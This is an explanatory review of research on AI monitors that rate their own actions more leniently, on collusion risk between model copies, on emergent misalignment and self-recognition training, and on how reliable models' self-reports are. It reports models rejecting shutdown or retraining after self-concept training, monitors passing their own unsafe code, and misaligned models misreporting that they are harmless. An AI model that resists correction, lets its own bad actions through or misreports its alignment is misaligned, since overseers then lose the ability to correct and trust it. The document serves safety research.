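| Who produced the action | Rated in a fresh user turn | Rated in an assistant turn |
|---|---|---|
| The rater's own weights | Little or no leniency | Strongest leniency |
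| Another model or a person | Little or no leniency | Weak or absent for most code, sometimes clear in the prepared computer-use scenarios |

The self that matters here depends on the weights, the conversation and the assistant role together. A monitor is most lenient toward an action that its weights would produce in the current conversation and that appears in the assistant role, where they would have produced it. Another instance with the same weights is strict when it reads the action in a new conversation, and most of the leniency on code disappears when the text in the assistant role comes from another model.

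The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 different amounts of hidden reasoning on the security task and found that more reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias, though the bias weakened in some cases after longer reasoning. The researchers suggest this happened because the reasoning was no longer in the rater's context, so the action followed less directly from the remaining text and the situation was less fully on-policy.

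### Recognition or consistency

The researchers conclude that models recognise their own answers in some way. If the assistant turn alone made a rater generous, it would be just as generous to other models' patches placed there. Lack of knowledge also can't explain why a model overlooks flaws in most of its failing patches, because it would then overlook them in the baseline too, where the separation is near-perfect.

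However, a model could be lenient towards its own actions without recognising them as its own. When it rates an action in the original conversation, it also sees the context that led to the action, such as the instructions and the code. On the security task, the model may have written unsafe code because it believed a planted comment, and if that comment is still in the context, the model could believe it again during review. Another model's patch would fit less well, because the rater would have drawn different conclusions from the same context. The rater would then favour its own action because it agrees with the reasoning behind it, regardless of who wrote it.

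A reader of the post asked how much of the effect comes from this lead-up and how much from the rated text appearing twice in the context. Repetition is an unlikely explanation for the ratings of code correctness, because the published prompt refers to the patch above without repeating it. The lead-up remains a serious possibility, which researchers could test by moving the whole conversation, including the action, into a user turn. If the model were still lenient, the lead-up would be enough to cause the leniency, and if it were not, being in an assistant turn would matter.

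Without this control, the comparison with a new conversation changes several things at once. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) acknowledges the same limitation in its own comparison, since conversations with and without earlier replies also differ in length and message position.

Models tend to stay consistent with answers they can see. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes belonged to a city. They then showed it advice, supposedly from another model of known accuracy, and let it answer again. The model changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when its first answer was visible, and in 32.5% when the researchers had replaced that answer with "xx". When the advice was blank, the model never changed a visible answer. It was not blindly copying,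 since on a very easy task it corrected 74.5% of the wrong answers that the researchers had substituted for its own.

The preference for the visible answer disappeared when the researchers told the model that the answer came from another language model. The model changed the answer about equally often whether it was visible (33.2%) or hidden (31.3%). This suggests that the model had favored its own answer rather than simply anchoring on any answer it saw.

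A statement about authorship thus had a large effect in this experiment and almost none in *Self-Attribution Bias*. The two results may still be compatible, because telling a model who acted may remove leniency but not create it. Kumaran and colleagues told the model that an answer was not its own when it would otherwise have assumed that it was. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, the statements accompanied actions in a user turn, where nothing else suggested that the rater had taken them.

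In an appendix to the monitoring study, the researchers write that in their comparisons between models, they told the rater that a different model had produced the output. The main text describes the off-policy format without mentioning this. If they did tell the raters, that could explain part of why the raters were stricter with other models' actions, and the study would be weaker evidence that the raters recognised their own.

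A model might also respond to its own text without being able to report that it recognises it. In OLMo-3 32B, the entropy difference depends on both the weights and the turn, as the leniency does. At first, training produced this difference only in assistant turns. Nobody has yet tested whether the difference causes the leniency.

### Errors that models correct only in the user's text

Whether a model corrects a mistake can also depend on where the mistake appears. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own turn, then let the model continue. In the simplest case, the question is what 1 + 1 equals and the inserted answer is 3. The model typically points out the mistake when it is in the user's message, but often ends its turn without correcting it when the mistake is in its own turn.

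Tsui calls this the self-correction blind spot and measures it as

$$1 - \frac{\text{accuracy after an error in the model's own turn}}{\text{accuracy after the same error in the user's message}}.$$

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B reached the right answer on 90.6% of very simple questions when the error was in the user's message, but on 46.2% when the error was in the model's own turn. This relative drop of 49% is the model's blind spot. The average blind spot was 64.5% across 14 open-weight models that do not reason before answering, and Claude Sonnet 4's was 41.4%.

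These models knew how to correct the errors, since they corrected the same ones when they appeared in a user's message. But the two situations differ in more than apparent authorship. After a user's message, the model has to write something, and a correction is an obvious reply, whereas in its own turn it can simply stop. Tsui could not vary role and position separately, and so limits the claim to conversational role rather than authorship. The inserted errors were also off-policy, so the effect does not require a model to recognise its own writing.

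Training explains much of the blind spot. The typical example in ordinary training dialogues contains no words that signal a correction, such as "Wait" or "However". The median example contains 30 such words in one large dataset written by reasoning models and 170 in another. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 reasoning examples, which often contain corrections, reduced that model's blind spot by 76%.

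Tsui also found a direction in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B that separates errors in the model's turn from errors in the user's turn. Pushing the activations towards the user-turn side made the models correct more of the errors in their own turns, although the text had not changed. Adding the word "Wait" hardly moved the activations along this direction, so it must work in another way.

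Tsui found little or no blind spot in reasoning models, but reasoning models that rated their own actions were still lenient, so the two failures probably have different causes. Tsui tested whether a model starts to correct itself without being asked. A monitor has been explicitly asked to check the action, so a habit of carrying on after a mistake cannot explain why its rating is too high.

The 64.5% is also weak evidence of how often models miss their own mistakes in ordinary use. Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, presented them in a user's message, and found that the models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. This shows that the models could have caught those errors in their own work. They may lack the knowledge to catch the rest, in which case moving the work to a new conversation would not help.

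### Leniency and cooperation between copies

A monitor might approve a bad action because it is lenient, or because it is deliberately helping another copy of itself. Researchers have measured only the leniency. Leniency requires no plan and no goal beyond answering the question, and it appears in models that give little reason to suspect hidden aims.

To cooperate deliberately, a monitor would have to recognise a copy's work across contexts, where no assistant turn marks the action as its own. The two copies would also need a shared aim that approving the action would serve. The monitoring study provides evidence of neither. Cooperation between separate copies would have to appear when raters read the actions in a new conversation, but there they were about as strict with their own actions as with others'. In their post, the researchers call it "very unlikely" that the results are explained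 by collusion by scheming models, which secretly pursue their own aims.

Recognition may become easier as models improve. Most of the 2025 models did poorly at recognising their own work from a single text in a user turn, while some newer models name the developer of certain texts almost perfectly. But a model that can identify the work of a copy may still have no reason to protect it, so tests of recognition cover only one of the two requirements.

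A monitor may let its own bad actions through even when developers have good evidence that the model is not scheming, and this leniency does not show that it is scheming. The two problems also need different remedies. Starting a new conversation should remove leniency that depends on the turn structure, but it would not prevent cooperation based on recognising shared weights. The natural precaution against such cooperation is a monitor built on a different model, even if that monitor is less capable.

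### Testing the monitor in its real format

Developers often test monitors on a fixed collection of good and bad actions. This is convenient because every monitor is tested on the same actions and the right answers are already known. But these actions are off-policy for the model under test. In the code-correctness comparison, the monitor's AUROC in the previous-turn format was 0.99 on another model's patches and 0.92 on its own. A developer who saw only the 0.99 would trust the monitor too much and might set the wrong threshold.

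A better test has the agent produce new actions on tasks where someone can establish what went wrong. The monitor then rates these actions in the format the finished system will use, with the same turns and earlier messages. The developer sets the threshold from these ratings and repeats the test when the weights change, because an older checkpoint's actions may no longer be on-policy for the new one.

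Seriously harmful actions are the hardest to obtain this way because most models rarely take them during a test. The researchers had to plant comments in code to get enough unsafe patches. Prepared transcripts can supply some of the missing actions, but a model may notice that it did not write the turns attributed to it. St. Amand and colleagues also warn that substituted text from weaker models may stand out by its quality alone.

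Moving the action to a new conversation is the simplest remedy for leniency, though its benefit for ordinary review is uncertain. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 produce 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts, inserted five errors into each, and had the same model review them. The F1 score for finding the errors was 28.6% in a new session and 27.1% for a single review in the original session, a difference that could easily be chance. A second review in the original session did clearly worse, at 21.7%. Because the errors were inserted rather than made by the model, the test may miss the leniency that a new session is supposed to remove.

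The monitoring study used short, simple interactions. It did not test agents that work through many turns, or systems that replace the early part of a long conversation with a summary. Such a summary could weaken the effect by removing the lead-up to an action, or preserve it by stating the agent's reasons but not the evidence against them.

Some monitoring methods would become different methods if the action were moved elsewhere. In "confessions", a model answers a request and then reports in the same conversation whether it did anything wrong, which corresponds to the previous-turn format. After seeing the comparisons between models, a commenter on the post who works with this method concluded that models do judge themselves more leniently in it. Prepared examples are therefore a poor substitute, for confessions, for the model's own recent answers, including ones in which it actually did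 something wrong.

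## Self-recognition training and the model's character

Post-training gives a language model its stable assistant character, and further training can damage that character. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned chat models to answer programming requests with insecure code. The training examples contained only programming tasks, yet the models sometimes endorsed harmful ideologies, gave manipulative advice or behaved deceptively on unrelated topics. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for broad misbehaviour that follows training on narrow sets of harmful or odd data.

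Marks and colleagues explain emergent misalignment through the assistant's character. A person who slips security holes into a customer's code is probably malicious in other ways too, so training on such code makes the assistant's character more malicious in general. If so, a model with a firmer sense of its own identity might be harder to corrupt. Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Self-Recognition Finetuning can Reverse and Prevent Emergent Misalignment* by training models to recognise their own text.

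### Recognition falls to chance

They used GPT-4.1, Qwen2.5 32B and ByteDance's Seed-OSS 36B. To cause emergent misalignment, they fine-tuned the models on unpopular aesthetic preferences, risky financial advice or bad medical advice. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 only on the aesthetic preferences.

The recognition task is the pairwise summary test from Panickssery and colleagues, with Claude 2.1 writing the other summary in each pair. The model's own summaries come from the checkpoint being trained or tested, so a newly misaligned model has to recognise summaries it wrote after the change.

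After the harmful training, all three models scored close to chance, although none of the datasets involved authorship. In an earlier forum post about the project, the researchers said GPT-4.1's summaries read much the same before and after the training. If that impression is right, the clues to authorship were still in the text, but the model no longer used them to answer the question.

The fine-tuned models also gave more varied answers to "Who are you?". The researchers asked this repeatedly, checked whether each answer contained the correct model or company name, and grouped answers with similar meanings. The original GPT-4.1 always named itself correctly and gave essentially one answer. After the aesthetic training, only 2% of its answers contained a correct name, and 100 answers fell into about 73 groups. Qwen trained on bad medical advice changed least. It gave a correct name in 95%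 of its answers, and its answers fell into about ten groups.

A model may give scattered answers without having lost its identity. Training on the aesthetic data teaches a model to state odd tastes, and some of GPT-4.1's answers did so, such as one declaring a passion for kazoo orchestras. The model may have carried the form of its training examples over to a new question. This explanation works less well for training on financial advice, after which Qwen and Seed-OSS still gave about 60 different kinds of answer.

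### Reversal does not need self-recognition

The researchers measured misalignment in four ways and averaged the results on a scale from 0 to 1. They counted wrong answers on TruthfulQA, a test built around common falsehoods, and harmful answers to eight open-ended questions. They also used two written scenarios to check whether the model would disrupt monitoring of its actions or frame a human colleague to gain power over company resources.

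The aesthetic training raised GPT-4.1's average from 0.03 to 0.49. A second round of training on 2,000 examples then brought it down to between 0.05 and 0.08, whether the examples were of recognition, correct financial advice, correct medical advice or general-knowledge questions. Recognition training left the most errors on TruthfulQA, at 0.25 compared with 0.12 to 0.15 for the others. It was also the least effective of the four on Qwen, while correct advice worked best on Seed-OSS.

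Reversing the misalignment is therefore poor evidence that identity plays a special role. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) also notes that other researchers have found several ways to realign misaligned models quickly.

Tagade and colleagues suggest that training reverses the misalignment when it restores an ability that the harmful data had damaged. They tested this on Qwen with word counting. The aesthetic data had made Qwen much worse at counting words and the financial data slightly worse, and in both cases training on word counting reduced misalignment. The medical data had improved Qwen's counting, and the same training had no effect on misalignment in that case. These results fit the explanation, but they cover only one ability in one model, and the reduction in misalignment was large for the financial data even though that data had only slightly damaged counting.

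In the forum post, the researchers had made a stronger claim, that recognition training works because it makes a model reason about its own output. They based this on the finding that training Qwen and Seed-OSS to pick the longer of two summaries hardly affected their misalignment. The paper uses four measures, whereas the post relied on TruthfulQA, and it includes benign training that reverses misalignment just as well as recognition training. It drops the stronger claim for reversal and keeps a role for identity only in prevention.

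### Prevention is the better case

To test prevention, the researchers gave each model the benign training before the harmful training. On GPT-4.1, all four kinds of benign training lowered average misalignment, but only recognition training improved all four measures. Training on correct advice worsened TruthfulQA results but reduced the disruption of monitoring, and training on general knowledge had the reverse effects.

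Recognition training was also the most consistent preparation on the other two models, Qwen and Seed-OSS. On Qwen, it gave the lowest misalignment for the aesthetic and financial data, whereas training on correct advice of either kind left the model more misaligned after the financial data than no preparation did. On Seed-OSS, recognition training worked best for the aesthetic and medical data, but correct medical advice worked better for the financial data. Recognition training did not substantially increase misalignment for any combination of model and dataset.

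The researchers also tried to damage the models' self-recognition through what they call identity confusion training, which used the same pairs of summaries but assigned the label "yours" at random. On Qwen and Seed-OSS, this training increased misalignment whether it came before or after the harmful data. OpenAI's safety checks rejected every GPT-4.1 model trained on the random labels and the harmful data, so there are no measurements for that model.

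Random labels might increase misalignment for reasons unrelated to identity, since they reward a model for ignoring the evidence it is given. Researchers could test this by randomising the answers in a task such as word counting and checking whether misalignment rises as much.

### Strengthened character or one more benign task

Tagade and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment destabilises the assistant's character and that recognition training protects it. They also say that the method's effectiveness does not depend on whether the task involves genuine self-knowledge. This caution is sensible, but it weakens their conclusion. If a model can pass the task without any knowledge of itself, the training's success doesn't show that a stronger sense of self prevented the misalignment.

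For GPT-4.1, one specific reason for doubt is that its summaries were consistently longer than Claude 2.1's, according to the forum post, so it could learn to give the right answers just by picking the longer text. The post also reported that recognition training prevented less misalignment when it used the same system prompt as the later harmful training. We would expect the opposite if recognition training strengthened the model's ordinary character. The researchers suspected that a different prompt creates a decoy identity, and that the harmful training then mostly affects that identity.

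The most useful missing control would use the same format to train a model to distinguish between summaries from two unrelated models, with no mention of itself. If this training protected the model equally well, practice in comparing texts would be enough to explain the result.

The researchers also removed the default system prompt that Qwen's software adds during fine-tuning, which tells the model it is Qwen. This made the harmful training less effective for all three datasets, and misalignment from the financial data fell by more than half. They conclude that emergent misalignment depends on the model having a coherent character. But a model can also learn to misbehave when it sees a particular piece of text, whatever that text is about. Removing the prompt from training but not from testing would then weaken the effect even if the prompt had nothing to do with identity.

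The best-known case of emergent misalignment, GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code, fits the theory least. The model still gave consistent answers about who it was, and interventions aimed at its self-image worked less well than they did on the model trained on aesthetic data. The researchers take this weaker effect as support for the theory, because such interventions should help most where identity has broken down. But the model became broadly misaligned while still identifying itself consistently, so a breakdown of identity can't be necessary for broad misalignment.

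One of these interventions mixes the model's descriptions of itself into the harmful training data. On GPT-4.1 with the aesthetic data, this reduced misalignment more than mixing in ordinary benign examples did. When combined with a prompt that presents the bad behaviour as requested, it also made the model learn fewer of the unpopular preferences the data were meant to teach, so part of the protection may come from the model learning less.

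Two rival accounts would give identity a different role. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) holds that a misaligned model has acquired a new, coherent and lasting disposition that carries over between tasks. On this view, the assistant's character has been replaced, not just disturbed. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, studied 12 open models and found that the misalignment appeared late in training, after the model had nearly finished learning the narrow task. In their medical experiments, stopping training earlier kept untruthfulness from spreading in 67% of cases. If excessive training is the cause, self-recognition may fail alongside other abilities without contributing to the misalignment.

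A well-behaved initial character is not enough to protect a model from harmful fine-tuning. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), models that pre-training had made less misaligned still became misaligned after each of three kinds of such fine-tuning. Self-recognition training either strengthens something that this pre-training did not, or protects models in a way that has little to do with character.

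### Models that disown their harmful answers

In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) found that only some misaligned models identify with their harmful answers. All of them should if harmful training replaced the assistant with a single malicious character. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful data, then asked each resulting model which of two descriptions of AI systems, one aligned and one misaligned, it resembled more.

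Models trained on risky financial, extreme-sports or bad medical advice picked the misaligned description in 96 to 100% of runs. Models trained on insecure code, security advice or legal advice picked the aligned description every time, but they were not much safer overall. When the researchers took the worst of ten answers to each of 350 questions, that answer was harmful for 65% of questions after training on insecure code, 97% after security advice and 92% after legal advice, compared with 87 to 93% for the first group.

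Each model was then shown one of its own answers beside an alternative and picked the one it would be more likely to produce. The financial model picked its own answer 99% of the time when that answer was clearly harmful, while the insecure-code model did so only 14% of the time. But the insecure-code model picked its own answer 97% of the time when that answer was harmless.

This barely tests self-recognition, because the model's own answer was always paired with one that took the opposite stance, so one was harmful and the other harmless. A model that picked the harmless text 86% of the time, regardless of who wrote it, would identify 86% of its harmless answers as its own but only 14% of its harmful ones. The insecure-code model's results were close to this, and its accuracy was about 55.5% with both kinds of answer weighted equally. The test shows which kind of answer a model associates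 with itself, which doesn't require it to recognize its own writing.

The researchers repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1 70B and found a similar but weaker split. The last column is the average of the two before it.

| Harmful training data | Picks the misaligned description | Claims its harmful answers | Claims its harmless answers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 95% | 90% | 59% | 74.5% |
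| Extreme-sports advice | 81% | 81% | 59% | 70% |
| Bad medical advice | 76% | 67% | 57% | 62% |
| Insecure code | 1% | 25% | 88% | 56.5% |
| Security advice | 10% | 30% | 71% | 50.5% |
| Legal advice | 14% | 41% | 65% | 53% |

The first three averages are unreliable, because those models produced only six to eight harmless answers each.

Comparing the two studies suggests that the name a model gives itself and its moral character can change separately. Tagade and colleagues found that Qwen trained on financial advice gave its right name in only 40% of answers, while Qwen trained on medical advice did so in 95%. Weckauff and colleagues found that Qwen almost always identified with the misaligned description after either kind of training. The two teams used different training settings, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it makes "Who are you?" look like a poor test of whether a model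 has kept its aligned character.

In a preliminary analysis, Weckauff and colleagues also found that the activations linked to harmful behaviour and those linked to self-assessment lie along nearly perpendicular directions. Changing one would then leave the other mostly unaffected, which could explain how a model can give harmful answers while describing itself as aligned.

Their attempts to change a misaligned model's self-image do not clearly support the idea of protecting identity. They trained models on 600 dialogues in which the assistant claims to be conscious. When used after harmful training, these dialogues reduced both harmful answers and self-assessed misalignment, but dialogues in which the assistant denies being conscious reduced harmful answers about as much. Both sets present the assistant as an AI reflecting on its nature, which may have reinforced its usual character. A third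 set, about self-awareness, did not have the same effect. When used before the harmful training, the consciousness dialogues hardly changed the rate of harmful answers.

### A firm identity can also make a model resist change

Strengthening a model's identity may do more than protect its values, depending on what the model identifies with. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained versions of five open models, including gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 31B, to identify with one of five things: the weights, the instance, the model family, the model's goal or its preferences. Each version learned from 1,200 short dialogues that stated what "I" refers to and when it ends. The dialogues contained no wishes, intentions or value judgments.

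The researchers then described plans to end one of these things and keep the others, and asked the model to approve or decline. Each version became more likely to reject the plan that would end what it identified with. Models that identified with their weights rejected deletion of the weights 45 percentage points more often than before training, and models that identified with the instance rejected a restart 52 points more often. For the family, preferences and goal, the increases were 27, 24 and 8 points. In 14 of the 20 other pairings of model and plan, rejections became less frequent, so the training did not produce a general reluctance to change.

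The same training changed how the models viewed copies. Before training, they almost never said that an identical deployment elsewhere was themselves. After training, the versions that identified with weights, goals or preferences said this in 70 to 83% of answers, while the version that identified with the instance never did. Models that identified with their weights approved their own shutdown in 74% of cases when an identical copy took over, but in 18% when an unrelated model did. The four versions whose "self" can exist in several places also approved making a copy of themselves in 42 to 53% of cases, up from 15%, although the copy served no purpose.

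These results show what models say in invented scenarios with fixed options. The models could not act, and the researchers trained each version only once. Some comparisons rest on few baseline answers, because the original gpt-oss-120b usually refused to answer and reached a decision in only 9 of 64 trials about replacing its weights. The researchers also trained the models on the conditions under which "you end". In human writing, people usually want to avoid their own end, and the models may have picked up that attitude.

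Recognition training may therefore make a model less willing to be retrained or replaced, though no one has tested this. The task rewards a model for applying "you" to text that the same weights wrote in another conversation, which is close to telling it that it is its weights. St. Amand and colleagues found that such training can make a judge favour its own answers. A developer who uses it to protect a model's values should also check the model's willingness to be retrained or replaced.

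### What self-reports can and cannot show

Some evidence supports asking a model whether it is aligned. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, then retrained them on correct versions. At each stage, they asked the models to rate themselves on traits such as good or evil and honest or dishonest. Across 15 models, these ratings had a rank correlation of 0.79 with measured harmfulness.

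Despite the correlation, the trivia models' self-assessed misalignment fell much further after the repair than their harmfulness did. Average harmfulness rose to 0.71 and then fell only to 0.43, well above the original models' 0.07, while self-assessed misalignment fell from 0.62 to 0.14. The largest model recovered well, but the two smaller ones remained quite harmful while describing themselves as mostly harmless. A developer who relied on their self-reports would have stopped the repair too early.

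A model can also give a self-report that matches its behaviour without examining itself. Weckauff and colleagues propose that, in the models that identified with the misaligned description, training had shifted the assistant towards a malicious character, which then described itself as malicious when asked. Such a report is still useful as a warning, but it depends on the model staying in that character when asked about itself, and in three of their six training conditions it did not.

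The result also depends on how the question is asked. The three models that always picked the aligned description still rated themselves between 0.28 and 0.41 on a scale where 1 means fully misaligned, compared with 0.04 for the original Qwen. This shift was not visible in a forced choice between two extreme descriptions, but comparing the models' ratings with the original checkpoint's would have shown it.

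Self-reports are much less informative about how an ordinary model will behave in a particular situation. *Strangers to Themselves* compared nine models' predictions about themselves with their measured behaviour on nine evaluations, such as how often they lie under pressure or abandon a correct answer when a user objects. The models included Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. When the models had only a description of the situation, their predictions were almost unrelated to their behaviour, with an average correlation of 0.04. The correlation rose to 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions.

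Even that modest success did not require self-knowledge. Models' answers about "capable AI agents in general" predicted their own behaviour about as well as their answers about themselves did (0.28), and the average of what other models said about themselves predicted it better (0.35). The one clear effect of asking about "you" was to make the answers more flattering. On evaluations where a high rate is bad, models put their own rate about 15 percentage points lower than that of AI agents in general. The larger models were not measurably better at describing themselves.

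These findings are compatible with the correlation of 0.79. Vaugrante and colleagues compared models before and after training that drastically changed their behaviour, and a broad shift in character can show up in many kinds of answer. *Strangers to Themselves* examined smaller differences, such as the subjects on which a model gives in most often. A self-report may reveal that something has gone badly wrong but give little information about where a model will fail.

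A model's admission that it is misaligned is stronger evidence than a denial. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is misaligned. Suppose also that aligned models always say they are aligned, and that misaligned models say they are aligned half the time, as three of the six Qwen models did. If the model says it is aligned, the chance that it is misaligned falls from 10% to about 5%. This figure is only an illustration, because the six datasets are not a random sample of what can go wrong. Measuring the model's behaviour directly would usually be more informative. This also requires repeated sampling, because all the misaligned Qwen models looked more harmful over ten answers per question than over one.

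Training a model to describe itself better does not easily solve the problem. *Strangers to Themselves* fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour, and they got better at predicting the behaviour covered by the training. But the training also changed that behaviour, so the models were partly describing how they had behaved before. Training on self-descriptions can also pass misalignment from one model to another. When Tagade and colleagues fine-tuned the original GPT-4.1 on self-descriptions from its misaligned version, it became slightly more misaligned than that version. Fine-tuning it on its own self-descriptions had no such effect. A developer who collects self-reports to check a model should therefore keep them out of later training data until the model has passed other tests.
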